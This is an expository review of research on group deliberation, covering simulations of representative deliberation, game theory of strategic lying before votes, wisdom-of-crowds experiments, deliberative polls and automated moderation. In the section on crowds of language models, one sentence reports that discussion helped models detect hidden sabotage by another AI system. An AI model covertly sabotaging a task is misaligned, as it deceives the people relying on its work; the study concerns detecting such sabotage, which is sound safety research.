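In the models described so far, everyone hears every speaker, which is impossible in a large population. In *The epistemic advantages of representative deliberation*, Berger, Singer and colleagues (2026) compared this arrangement with a two-tier one in a computer simulation of 169 people.

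The program creates 500 reasons, each with a positive or negative weight, and the right answer is the sign of their total. With five reasons weighted −2, 0.23, 0.8, −8 and 5.2, for example, the total is −3.77, so the right answer is negative. Each agent starts with seven reasons and takes the side that their total supports.

In full deliberation, a random agent states one of its reasons at each step, and all the others add it to their own. In the two-tier version, the agents spend half the steps talking in 13 separate cells of 13 agents each. Each cell then gets a new agent as its representative, which asks random members for their strongest reason that it has not yet heard, and stops when it has seven reasons. The 13 representatives talk to one another for the remaining steps. This structure is similar to that of planning cells, a real process in which parallel groups of citizens pass recommendations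 to a second tier.

Berger and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and measured the share of agents who ended up on the right side. In the two-tier version, they counted only the 13 representatives. The results below assume perfect memory and moderate differences in the strength of the reasons.

| Steps of discussion | More accurate arrangement | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Representatives | About 4% |
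| 30 | Representatives | 0.7% |
| 100 | Everyone together | 4.6% |
| 1,000 | Everyone together | 6.3% |

The representatives stayed ahead of full deliberation for longer when a few reasons had most of the weight. In the setting with the most unequal weights, full deliberation did not overtake them within 1,000 steps.

Limited memory also helped the representatives. Berger and colleagues let each agent remember seven reasons and tested two rules for which ones it forgot. When agents dropped their weakest reason, the representatives did between 1.4 and 13.3 per cent better after five steps, but the two arrangements did equally well in long discussions. When agents preferred to drop reasons that contradicted their current view, the representatives still did between 0.7 and 4.8 per cent better after 1,000 steps, although the smallest of these differences could be due to chance.

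The first of two causes is sifting. A representative collects the strongest reasons in its cell, while an agent in a short full meeting hears only a few reasons chosen at random. Given enough time, an agent with perfect memory in a full meeting hears nearly everything the group knows, including many weak reasons that the representatives never collected, and the advantage shifts to the full meeting.

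The second cause is that discussion starts afresh when the representatives take over. Agents who forget inconvenient reasons generally settle into fixed positions within ten steps, and none changed sides after the ninetieth. The representatives bring together reasons from cells that had got stuck, and their accuracy improves by about 2.3 per cent in their first ten steps. To check that sifting was not responsible, Berger and colleagues made the representatives favour reasons that fitted the view they already held. This made no significant difference to the result.

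Berger and colleagues also conclude that representatives do better on difficult questions, where the reasons for and against nearly balance. The evidence for this is weak, because the regression behind it, which also includes how unequal the reasons are, explains only 0.4 per cent of the variation between runs. They suggest that full deliberation leads a group to read too much into the evidence it happens to have. But the missing reasons are equally likely to point either way, so an agent who adds up everything it knows is already making the best possible guess.

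The comparison also favors the representatives because collecting seven strong reasons takes none of the allotted time. After a discussion of only five steps, much of their lead may come from this uncounted search. A fairer test would count the search time, or let a full meeting begin by asking everyone for their best argument.

The simulated representatives also have no aims of their own, unlike real ones, so they never suppress a reason that would hurt them or favour one that would please their supporters. All agents agree on which conclusion a reason supports and how strongly, and representatives pass reasons to the second tier without distortion. A real representative could mistake the loudest argument in a cell for the strongest. The simulation therefore shows that a second tier need not lose accuracy, and may gain some, if its members faithfully pass on the best evidence.

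Dividing people into separate groups can also do harm if the groups last. *Talk isn't Always Cheap*, an INSEAD working paper, describes a simulation in which members learn from those they consider expert but also conform to win approval. Discussion helped a group outperform its best member if people recognised expertise better than chance and the network contained no cliques or isolated members. Berger and colleagues' cells are cliques at first, but the second round breaks them up. Their model also leaves out pressure to conform.

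### Why people might lie before a vote

All these models assume that people tell the truth, even if they choose what to disclose. Game theorists ask whether honesty is in people's interest. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) uses the example of a jury of three. The defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and each juror privately receives one piece of evidence that points the right way with probability *p*. Before voting, the jurors report their evidence to one another, but nobody can check the reports.

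The jurors all want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but they disagree about how much proof is enough. Cautious jurors would convict only if all three pieces of evidence point to guilt, while strict jurors would convict if at least one does. Each juror knows their own type but not the others'.

When conviction requires a unanimous vote, a strict juror whose evidence points to innocence has a reason to lie about it. If the other two jurors report honestly, her report can change the verdict only when both have evidence of guilt and at least one of them is cautious. In that case she wants a conviction, and she can get it only by falsely reporting evidence of guilt. If it turns out that neither of the others has such evidence, she can still secure an acquittal with her own vote. She therefore risks nothing by lying, and the others cannot rely on her report.

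Under majority rule, the same lie can backfire. If the other two jurors are strict and have evidence of innocence, they will believe her, vote to convict, and outvote her. Suppose each juror is equally likely to be strict or cautious and the evidence is right 70 per cent of the time. Her lie then changes the verdict to the one she wants in about 5 per cent of cases and to the one she doesn't want in about 9 per cent, so she does better to be honest. A cautious juror with evidence of guilt also does better to be honest, by a similar argument.

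Even under majority rule, a juror may have reason to lie. If each of the other jurors has a 70 per cent chance of being cautious, the lie is less likely to backfire, and a strict juror is honest only if the evidence is right at least 86 per cent of the time. More accurate evidence makes it more likely that the other jurors have seen the same thing she has.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that the problem with unanimity is general. Under that rule, everyone reports honestly in equilibrium only if the members would always agree once they had all the evidence. The result runs against the intuition that people talk most openly when they must all agree. It also suggests that members should not declare their biases before the discussion. Peter Coughlan had shown in 2000 that no voting rule makes full honesty an equilibrium when people have different biases and know one another's.

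These conclusions assume that nobody can check what jurors report. If jurors can produce proof of guilt, such as a document, the case for unanimity becomes stronger. A strict juror cannot invent such proof, and a cautious juror who has some can safely show it under unanimity, because she can still block a conviction she considers premature. The others can then conclude that anyone who shows nothing has no evidence of guilt. Under majority rule, a cautious juror might hide a damning document for fear that two strict jurors would convict on that alone. Whether a voting rule encourages openness therefore depends on whether members can prove what they report.

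### Does the voting rule matter?

In *Deliberative Voting*, Gerardi and Yariv (2006) let jurors communicate in any way they like before they vote, in public or in private and over any number of rounds. They prove that all voting rules that require more than one vote but fewer than all votes to convict have the same set of possible equilibrium outcomes. A simple majority, two thirds and five sixths can therefore all lead to the same decisions.

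In the proof, the group settles on a verdict during the discussion, and then everybody votes for it. If the rule doesn't require unanimity for either verdict, one person voting differently would not change the result, so nobody has a reason to do so. What people say in the discussion depends on how the group will use their information, and that use does not depend on how many votes the rule requires. When the rule requires unanimity, a single juror can overturn the agreed verdict, so fewer outcomes are possible.

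Without discussion, different voting rules can lead to different verdicts. In an example with four jurors, a rule that needs two votes to convict has an equilibrium in which the first three vote according to their evidence and the fourth always votes to acquit. To get the same verdicts under a rule that needs three votes, the fourth juror would have to vote to convict every time. She would refuse when her own evidence pointed to innocence, because in the cases where her vote decided the verdict, the chance of guilt would be only 50 per cent, and she requires 60 per cent to convict. If the four can talk before voting, they can reach these verdicts under either rule.

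This fits Austen-Smith and Feddersen's conclusion that unanimity is the exception. But the theorem only establishes what is possible. Under the same rule, everyone might share all their information or nobody might believe anybody, and the theorem does not predict which will happen. The proof also has people vote for verdicts they dislike because their own vote makes no difference. Gerardi and Yariv show that this can still be reasonable as long as nobody wants one verdict whatever the evidence, but many political meetings would include someone who does.

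### Honesty in larger groups

The most troubling result for deliberation at scale comes from *In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation* (Meirowitz 2007), which models groups whose members may want different things even when they agree on the facts. In the model, honesty is an equilibrium only if people of every type are optimistic that most of the group shares their preferences. People who expect to be outvoted have a reason to mislead the majority.

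Group size matters because people who are a minority in the population can easily be a majority in a small group. Suppose 40 per cent of a population holds a view. Someone with that view in a random group of three has a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the other two agrees, which makes a majority. In a random group of 101, at least 50 of the other 100 would have to agree, which has a less than 3 per cent chance of happening. So the same person can have good reason to be honest in the small group but mislead the large one.

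Meirowitz concludes that adding participants brings in more information but may also make honest discussion harder to sustain. In many reasonable cases the second effect is stronger, and excluding some people at random improves the group's decision. This gives small panels chosen by lot an advantage unrelated to speaking time. In some settings, however, participants stay honest whatever the group's size, and as the group grows its decision approaches the one a fully informed majority would make.

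Odora (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion in *Deliberation and Voting*. In his model, one candidate is sometimes the correct choice, and at other times voters disagree over ideology. He proves that honest communication is not an equilibrium under any voting rule once the electorate is large enough.

Both results concern people who don't mind lying and face no penalty for it, which is the hardest case for honesty. In an electorate of millions, one person's report would almost never change the outcome, so the expected gain from a lie is tiny. Even a slight dislike of lying, or a small risk of getting caught, could outweigh it. Organised groups are a greater worry, because a party or company that spreads the same false report through thousands of members can expect to change the outcome.

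## Experiments on questions with a known answer

In models, discussion can make a group more or less accurate, depending on who speaks and how listeners use what they hear. To find out what happens in real groups, experimenters ask questions with a known answer, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and measure how far people's estimates are from the truth before and after they talk.

### Five thousand people in an auditorium

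Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, ran such an experiment with 5,180 people at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. It had three stages:

1. A speaker on stage read out eight general-knowledge questions, and everyone wrote down their own estimates, with 20 seconds for each.
2. People in neighbouring seats formed groups of five, plus a sixth person who only recorded answers. The speaker repeated four of the questions, and the groups had one minute to agree on an answer to each.
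3. Everyone answered all eight questions again on their own and could keep or change their first estimates.

The groups discussed the number of goals in the 2010 football World Cup, the number of times the word "alegría" (joy) appears in a well-known song, the sum of the numbers on a roulette wheel, and the price of a barrel of oil in 1970.

Even without discussion, the mean of everyone's first estimates had 52 per cent less error than individual estimates did. To measure what discussion added, Navajas and colleagues used the 280 groups with complete answers from all five members, or 1,400 people. One group's answer, or the average of two, was no more accurate than the average of the first estimates of the same five or ten people. The average of three group answers was more accurate than the average of the first estimates of the same 15 people, and the average of four had 49 per cent less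 error than the average of all 1,400 first estimates. Individuals' own estimates also had 31 per cent less error after the discussion than before.

Four groups can beat 1,400 people because averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. The audience's mean first estimate for the World Cup was 108 goals, and the correct number is 145. Asking more people from the same audience would not have closed that gap of 37. If *m* answers are independent, the expected squared error of their average is

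(shared error)² + (variance of the answers)/m

Suppose that group answers centre on 130 goals with a standard deviation of 50. One group's answer is typically off by 52 goals, the average of two by 38, of three by 33 and of four by 29. The average of three or more groups is therefore typically closer to the truth than the average of a crowd of any size whose shared error is 37 goals. Navajas and colleagues did find that the groups' agreed answers had less shared error than the averages of their members' first estimates.

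Navajas and colleagues also tested whether people improved just because they had a second try, or because groups combined their members' first estimates by some simple rule. On the four questions that nobody discussed, the error of the averages fell by less than 3 per cent on the second try. To test the simple rules, they calculated what each group would have answered under seven of them, including taking the mean, taking the median, ignoring outliers, and adopting the most confident member's estimate. The groups' real answers were more accurate than those produced by any of the seven.

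A laboratory repeat with 100 students also suggested that groups relied more on sharing arguments than on averaging estimates. When asked how their groups had reached agreement, the students rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" 7.7 out of 10 on average, and averaging estimates about 4. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with the seven rules, because people may not remember accurately how they reached a decision. The average of four of these student groups' answers was also more accurate than the average of all 5,180 first estimates from the auditorium.

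The result is less certain than its p-values suggest. Some are as small as 10⁻⁹⁶, but they come from 1,000 random draws from the same 280 groups, so they provide little evidence of how the method would do on questions other than these four. The study also compared the method with the crowd's mean, which is not always the best summary of a crowd. For the song, the median first estimate was 21, the correct answer, so no group could have beaten it. For the oil price, the median was 150 cents and the correct answer was 180, while a few enormous guesses raised the raw mean to 6,445. Navajas and colleagues discarded the most extreme answers before making their comparisons, which reduces this problem. On the other two questions, the mean was closer to the correct answer than the median was.

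### When people only see each other's numbers

An earlier experiment had suggested that people should keep their estimates to themselves. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 people, in groups of 12, to estimate quantities such as the population of a city. Some participants saw their group's average answer and could then revise their own, but they did not talk to each other. Their estimates became more alike, but the group's collective estimate did not become more accurate.

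An invented example shows how this happens. Three people guess that the Eiffel Tower is 100, 200 and 600 metres tall. The mean is 300, which is 24 metres short of the correct 324, and the guesses are off by 208 metres on average. The three then see the mean and move nine tenths of the way towards it, to 280, 290 and 330. Each guess is now much closer to the truth, and the average error is 28 metres, but the mean is still 300.

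Convergence can also mislead an outsider. The first three guesses covered a wide range, from which an outsider could correctly infer that nobody knew the answer. The revised guesses spanned only 50 metres, and the truth lay near the edge of that range. In larger crowds it can fall outside the range. Lorenz and colleagues found that people also became more confident after their estimates converged, although they had little reason to be.

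Copying harms a crowd's average estimate most when it spreads through the whole crowd. Suppose 1,000 people make estimates whose individual errors have a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of about 0.03. If everyone influences everyone else, and any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of the average is 0.71, and adding more people barely lowers it. If the same influence stays inside separate groups of five, the typical error is only about 0.05. Members of a group may still err in the same direction, but the errors of different groups largely cancel out because they are independent.

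The auditorium data fit this account. After the discussion, estimates became more alike within each group, but the groups' averages moved further apart. When Navajas and colleagues averaged estimates from people in different groups, the error was 26 per cent lower than when they averaged the same number of estimates from a few complete groups. The average of just five revised estimates, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of all the first estimates. However, keeping groups separate does not remove errors that every group shares.

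What people exchange also matters. The 2011 result surprised Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2015, *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*) because earlier research had found that people became more accurate when shown statistics or arguments from others. Navajas and colleagues cite the 2015 experiment as evidence that discussion in an online chat room improves estimates.

Later work suggests that social influence helps some crowds and harms others. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduces earlier experimental results with a simple mathematical model, in which the effect of influence depends on how diverse and how accurate the crowd is at the start. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyses four experiments with 2,885 people and finds that the effect depends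 jointly on the initial estimates and on how far influence is concentrated in a few people.

### Discussion across a whole room

The groups in the auditorium were small and separate. *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* (Mercier and Claidière, 2021) tested what happens when conversations overlap. At a science festival in 11 French towns, 1,958 people sat in 33 groups averaging 59 people. Each group worked on one problem, in silence for about five minutes, then in discussion for ten. People could talk with up to eight neighbours, who could in turn talk with theirs, so an idea could spread across the room. Everyone wrote down an answer every minute.

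Discussion helped most on two logic problems. In one, Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people think there is not enough information to tell, but the answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at John, who is not. If she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her.

| Problem | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion |
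|---|---|---|
| Paul and Linda | 12% | 84% |
| A baguette costs €1 more than a candy, and together they cost €1.10. What does the candy cost? (5 cents) | 41% | 91% |

Among the 13 groups that worked on these problems, only two had a majority with the right answer before the discussion, but all 13 did afterwards. A vote at the start would usually have chosen a wrong answer, as Condorcet's jury theorem predicts when most voters are mistaken. One person who understands the solution can explain it to a neighbour, who can check each step and pass it on.

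Questions of fact are harder to settle this way because someone who remembers the right number cannot prove it. Mercier and Claidière used two questions from the auditorium experiment. Discussing the number of lifts in the Empire State Building (73) made the mean estimate more accurate in all six groups. When groups discussed the number of World Cup goals, individuals' average error fell from 96 to 52, but the mean estimate moved closer to the truth in two groups and further from it in the other two.

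The results differed because the estimates moved in different ways. Nearly everyone had guessed too few lifts, and discussion shifted the whole group upwards, though the average individual error fell only from 55 to 48. For the World Cup, extreme guesses in both directions moved inwards while the mean stayed about as far from the truth as before, much as in the Eiffel Tower example. With only four groups, it is hard to know whether the question itself caused the difference.

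This experiment had no comparison group that kept thinking in silence while the others talked, so part of the improvement may have come from the extra time. But Mercier and Claidière show that answers improved faster in the first minutes of discussion than in the silent phase. They also describe an earlier experiment with a proper comparison. Groups of 11 to 25 people either discussed a logic problem or only saw their neighbours' answers, and the groups that talked improved faster.

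### Breaking a problem into parts

Researchers have since reproduced the main result of the auditorium experiment in other settings. Dezecache, Dockendorff and colleagues (2022), in *Democratic Forecast*, found that small groups predicted future events better than individuals and crowds did. Because the events had not happened yet, nobody could have remembered the answers. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, first circulated in 2025, repeated the experiment with 500 people in online chat rooms, in groups of four with up to five minutes per question. The groups' agreed answers had about 39 per cent less error than the averages of their members' first estimates. Researchers from the original study worked on both papers, so these are not fully independent replications.

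Ten trained raters scored each chat transcript on how far the group's members combined their first estimates and how far they broke the problem into parts and calculated a new answer. The second approach is often called Fermi estimation.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues give two examples of groups estimating the number of steps inside the Obelisk in Buenos Aires. One group compared first guesses of 75, 100, 300 and 400, considered 300, and settled on 250. In the other group, someone recalled that the Obelisk is about 70 metres tall. The group compared it to a building of about 20 floors and assumed 10 steps per floor, then raised this to 15, which gave 300. One member thought that was too high, so they also chose 250. The correct number is 206. The two methods led to the same answer here, but the second group's method had steps that its members could check and correct.

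Across all the conversations, groups that relied more on breaking the problem down made smaller errors. The correlation was only −0.20, so differences in method account for about 4 per cent of the variation in error. These groups had not started with better estimates, and longer conversations were not in themselves more accurate.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested for cause and effect by randomly assigning instructions to 60 new groups. They told half to split the question into smaller estimates, and the other half to share their first estimates and combine them as they liked. The groups that split the question made smaller errors, and their answers beat 73 per cent of their members' first estimates, compared with 63 per cent for the other groups. However, the evidence for the difference in error is thin. The p-value was 0.039, and the estimated effect was about a quarter of a standard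 deviation, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The test also treats several conversations by the same group as independent.

A further experiment tested whether people need a group to benefit from breaking problems down. All 160 participants were told to do this, but half worked in groups of four and half worked alone, writing out their reasoning in an empty chat room. Both halves improved on the questions they had worked through, but people in groups improved more. Phrases such as "too much" and "too little" were more common in the groups, which suggests that members corrected one another's intermediate steps. This is a fairer test of discussion than the comparison with undiscussed questions, because people in both conditions had the chance to work on the problem.

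Organisers could easily give real groups the same instruction, and it may also limit some of the harm that models of discussion predict. A group that only compares estimates may follow whoever sounds most confident, but writing down the number of floors and the steps per floor gives each member something specific to question.

### Crowds of language models

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, September 2026) applied the same design to large language models, which talked only to one another. It used three small, cheap models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model first answered alone several times. Groups with one copy of each model then exchanged short messages in a simulated chat room until all three gave the same answer or ten rounds had passed. At the start of the chat, each had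 only its own estimate and reasoning.

In the first task, the models estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar from 14 photographs. The average of a group's three initial estimates was typically off by a factor of about 2.8, and the answer the group agreed on was typically off by a factor of about 2.5. Models that saw only the others' numbers also improved, but less than those that talked. Discussion also helped the models judge which papers a scientific conference had accepted and detect hidden sabotage by another AI system.

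The hardest test was forecasting the 2026 football World Cup, because the results did not yet exist. For each of 44 events (12 group winners and 32 knockout matches), the models gave 12 independent forecasts and four group forecasts. The average of the group forecasts was more accurate than the independent average in 31 events. The group average was also statistically indistinguishable from the prices on Polymarket, a betting market, even though the models could not search for news and their training data ended about a year or more before the tournament.

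The match with the market is limited evidence of forecasting skill. With only 44 events, the test could not clearly separate even the market from the independent forecasts (p = 0.067). The favourites also won 35 of the 44 events, so any forecaster who knew roughly which teams were strong would have done fairly well.

The gain disappeared when a group consisted of three copies of the same model. On both the jar photographs and the conference papers, the agreed answers of such groups were no more accurate than the average of their members' first estimates, whichever model they used. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they have little to correct in one another. Researchers cannot run this test on people, since no two are identical, but the result supports the idea that discussion helps by bringing together different knowledge.

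Google's model, answering alone, was more accurate than the mixed groups on the jars and the World Cup, and Anthropic's was more accurate on the conference papers. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas argue that nobody could have known in advance which model would do best, so a mixed group is the safer choice. That is reasonable for a new kind of task, but for a recurring one, an organiser could test each model on past cases and use the most accurate. It is unknown whether larger and more capable models would gain as much from discussion.

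### When there is no answer key

In all the human experiments, people had a few minutes to discuss questions in which they had no personal stake. Participants in the chat rooms could enter a draw for five $100 prizes, but nobody gained from a higher or lower answer, so they had none of the reasons to mislead one another that game theorists study. Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusions to general knowledge and to settings without strategic voting.

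The questions were also easier to agree about than most political questions. Hamada, Nakayama and Saiki (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds and collective decision-making in a survival situation*, note that most such studies use relatively simple problems. The number of lifts in the Empire State Building has no bearing on anyone's political identity, whereas people discussing immigration or taxes may reject a sound argument because it comes from the other side. The participants were mostly students, conference-goers and visitors to a science festival, and all had chosen to take part.

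Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues suggest that groups could also break down more complex judgements. A group considering a flood barrier, for example, could separately estimate the height of future tides, the damage from a flood and the cost per metre of wall. Experiments on factual questions are relevant to each of these estimates, but how much of the riverside view to give up for safety would still be a matter of preference.

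Mercier and Claidière included two problems of this kind in their experiment. One was how much compensation a worker should receive for losing a little finger in an accident. The researchers expected discussion to have no systematic effect on the answers, and they drew no firm conclusions from the results. Discussion could have moved everyone towards the same sum, but there was no correct sum to measure the change against.

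## Deliberative polls compared with control groups

Most political questions have no correct answer against which to score a group. Researchers can still find out whether discussion changes people's opinions, provided they also know how much those opinions would have changed without it. The deliberative poll, which James Fishkin developed from a proposal of the late 1980s, can supply both figures. In its full form it works as follows:

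1. Organisers recruit a random sample of the population and pay people to take part.
2. Everyone answers a questionnaire about the issue.
3. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal.
4. They meet, often for a weekend, in randomly assigned small groups. A moderator draws in quiet members but does not steer the group towards agreement.
5. Each group chooses questions, which a panel of experts with competing views answers in front of all the participants.
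6. Participants answer the original questionnaire again, in private.
7. A separate sample, the control group, answers both questionnaires but gets no briefing and no discussion.

The groups reach no joint verdict. Their members' second answers supply the estimate of considered public opinion that Fishkin wants from a panel.

Suppose support for a flood barrier rises from 50 to 62 per cent among participants and from 50 to 54 per cent in the control group. The event accounts for eight points of the participants' rise, because the other four would have happened without it, through the news or the effect of answering the same questionnaire twice.

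### Who changes places with whom

In 2022 and 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta ran two very large online polls of this kind, the Meta Community Forums. The 2022 forum, on bullying and harassment in virtual reality, covered 32 countries, and the 2023 forum, on generative AI, covered four. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, compared the participants' answers with those of the control groups on 71 questions from the first forum and 44 from the second, all answered on a scale from 0 to 10.

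Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether discussion brings opinions closer together or drives them apart. Goyal and colleagues also asked whether people switch positions relative to one another, which they call opinion mixing. In this invented example, four people rate a proposal before a discussion, and the last two columns show two possible sets of ratings afterward.

| | Before | After, order kept | After, order mixed |
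|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Cleo | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Dan | 9 | 7 | 4 |

Both outcomes contain the ratings 3, 4, 6 and 7, so they have the same average and spread. But in one, everybody moves slightly towards the middle, while in the other, Ana becomes a supporter and Dan a sceptic. Kendall's rank correlation distinguishes them. It is the number of pairs of people who keep their order minus the number who reverse it, divided by the total number of pairs. Four people make six pairs. If all six keep their order, the correlation is 1. In the mixed outcome, Ana overtakes Ben and Dan, and Cleo overtakes Dan, so three pairs reverse and the correlation is 0.

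| | 2022: participants | 2022: controls | 2023: participants | 2023: controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| Median rank correlation | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Questions on which opinions spread out | 39% | 3% | 9% | 2% |
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |

Participants' opinions mixed more than the controls' did on 97 per cent of the questions in 2022 and 93 per cent in 2023. The difference was small, though. In 2022, about 65 per cent of pairs kept their order in the control group, compared with about 62 per cent among participants. Most of the mixing therefore also occurs when people just fill in a questionnaire twice, presumably because many hold no firm view on how a company should police virtual reality.

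Opinions in the control groups converged slightly on almost every question, without any discussion. Researchers who looked only at participants would have credited deliberation with any convergence they saw. Discussion made the direction of change less consistent across questions. In 2022, participants' opinions converged on 43 of the 71 questions and diverged on the other 28. In 2023, they converged on 40 of 44, typically by more than the controls' opinions did.

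Goyal and colleagues interpret mixing as a sign that people reconsidered their positions instead of conforming. The measure does not quite support this, because it covers people from many separate groups. Suppose Ben starts below Cleo. Ana and Cleo then both settle on 4 in one group, while Ben and Dan both settle on 6 in another. Everyone has conformed to their own group, yet Ben is now above Cleo. Random answers on the second questionnaire would also lower the correlation and make extreme opinions appear to soften, so the small extra softening that Goyal and colleagues found among participants is not independent evidence that people reconsidered.

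### What 116 transcripts add

Goyal and colleagues could compare what people said with how opinions changed at a third event, *Shaping Our Future*. In 2021, 617 people from 38 American colleges and universities discussed eight proposals, including a national popular vote for president and a wealth tax, in 116 group sessions. Language models rated each of 6,232 statements on whether it supported the proposal, whether it used examples or anecdotes to back up its point, and whether it added anything new.

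Groups' opinions moved towards the side that got more support in the conversation. When the average statement was halfway between neutral and supportive, the group's average opinion rose by 0.8 points more on the 11-point scale than when the average statement was neutral. On a typical proposal, 28 per cent of the group said nothing, and they moved in the same direction, by about three quarters as much. This makes it less likely that the pattern arose only because people who had already changed their minds spoke up.

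The link between spoken support and opinion change was stronger when speakers gave examples or anecdotes. Raising new points made no detectable difference to the link. Goyal and colleagues conclude that facilitators should encourage people to justify their positions. However, a vivid anecdote that proved nothing could also get a high score for justification. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's simulations, such easily absorbed evidence could mislead groups, so this result may reflect either a weakness or a strength of discussion.

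The event had no control group, and the groups' conversations were not experimentally varied, so the figures show only an association. The language model's stance ratings are also rough, as are human ones. When four graduate students rated 40 of the statements, all four agreed on only 15. In 150 of 160 comparisons, the model's rating was at least as close as one student's to the average of the other three.

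### A moderator that is a program

A poll of this kind needs one trained moderator for about every ten people. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the team that runs deliberative polls hopes to have hundreds of thousands of groups talking at once, but considered it too hard to train moderators even for thousands. The team therefore built a video platform that moderates the discussions automatically. The Community Forums and *Shaping Our Future* all used this platform.

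People who want to speak join a visible queue, and each turn lasts up to 45 seconds. The platform prompts members who have been silent, steps in when someone uses uncivil language, and takes the group through the agenda. It asks the members themselves to vote on whether they have covered the arguments for and against a proposal and are ready to move on. They also draft and rank the questions for the experts.

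Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), tested the platform on climate and energy policy. In September 2021, 962 Americans deliberated in 104 groups, and a control group of 661 people from the same survey panel answered the questionnaires. Participants' average position changed significantly on 66 of 72 proposals, nearly always towards doing more about climate change. For the 27 proposals that most divided the parties, Fishkin and colleagues combined the answers into a score from 0 (most in favour of climate action) to 10 (most opposed). Their estimates imply that participants who started at 8 moved about 1.1 points further towards action than controls with the same starting score, while participants who started at 2 moved only about 0.1 points further than their matching controls.

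The gap between the parties narrowed mainly because Republicans changed their views. Their support for many proposals rose from around 35 per cent to 55 per cent or more, although most remained wary of phasing out oil and gas by 2050. Democrats became more supportive of new nuclear plants. Participants also learned more about climate than the control group did. Those who had been most sceptical came to agree more, by more than a point out of ten, with statements such as that human emissions cause warming.

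One weakness of the comparison is that participants had agreed to spend many hours talking about climate, while controls had agreed only to answer questions. Fishkin and colleagues adjusted for age, education, party and other characteristics, but people who agree to deliberate may be more willing to change their minds.

Fishkin and colleagues report that participants rated the platform at least as highly as human moderators. Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues tested the comparison directly in *Good deliberation regardless of mode*. They randomly assigned 671 Finns to meet in person with a human moderator, online with a human moderator, or online with the automated moderator. All the groups discussed drug policy and fuel prices, and only the format differed. Opinions changed in similar ways in all three formats. With only about 220 people in each format, modest differences could have gone undetected,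 but the results give no sign that automated moderation makes discussion less effective. Kaisa Herne, one of the researchers, calls automated moderation considerably less expensive in Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*.

### Voting cycles and single-peaked preferences

Discussion could also make majority votes more coherent in a population that remains divided. Suppose a town is choosing between no flood barrier, a low one and a high one, and its voters form three equal groups.

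| Camp | Ranking before discussion | Ranking after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Savers | none, low, high | none, low, high |
| Moderates | low, high, none | low, high, none |
| Perfectionists | high, none, low | high, low, none |

Before the discussion, two camps out of three prefer no barrier to a low one, two prefer a low one to a high one, and two prefer a high one to none. This is a voting cycle, so the town has no Condorcet winner, an option that would beat each of the others head to head. If the town votes on two options and then votes between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can decide the result.

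The perfectionists cause the cycle because they would rather have no barrier than a low one. If discussion persuades them that a low barrier is better than none, the low barrier beats both alternatives. But each camp still has the same first choice, so the town is no closer to agreeing on what to build.

The new rankings are single-peaked, which means that the options can be put in one order for everyone (here none, low, high) so that each person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting on single-peaked rankings cannot cycle, and that the median voter's favourite wins.

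In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) used 13 issues from nine deliberative polls to test whether real discussion has this effect. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fit a single left-to-right order. In the example, this share rises from two thirds, the lowest possible with three options and no ties, to 100 per cent.

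| Type of issue | Average share before | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Little public attention (7 issues) | 49% | +14 points |
| Moderate attention (3 issues) | 31% | +12 points |
| Much public attention (3 issues) | 75% | −1 point |

The largest rise, from 52 to 80 per cent, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share their property-tax revenue, a question few residents had thought about. The share fell slightly on Australia's referendum on becoming a republic, which everyone had heard about. List and colleagues suggest that people have already discussed widely known issues like this a good deal in everyday life.

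These gains did not come from consensus, since participants' first choices became more divided on nine of the 13 issues. The gains were larger among participants who scored well on factual questions at the end, averaging 15 points compared with 5 for the rest. This fits the idea that people see what the options have in common as they learn about them. For example, they may realise that coal, gas and wind range from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean. But participants who scored well may also have read the briefing most closely, and a briefing that presents the options in that order could produce the same result.

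Most of these comparisons are between the same people before and after deliberation, but the New Haven poll included an experiment. Half the participants discussed tax sharing first and the local airport second, and the other half discussed them in the reverse order. In both halves, rankings of the tax options became more orderly mainly when participants discussed tax sharing, so the passage of time cannot explain the change.

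It is harder to say whether deliberation prevents cycles in practice, because the polls found none before deliberation. On all 13 issues, one option already beat or tied with every other. List and colleagues confirmed, though, using a million randomly generated electorates, that more orderly rankings make a cycle less likely. Deliberation did change the winning option on eight of the 13 issues.

### Do groups become more extreme?

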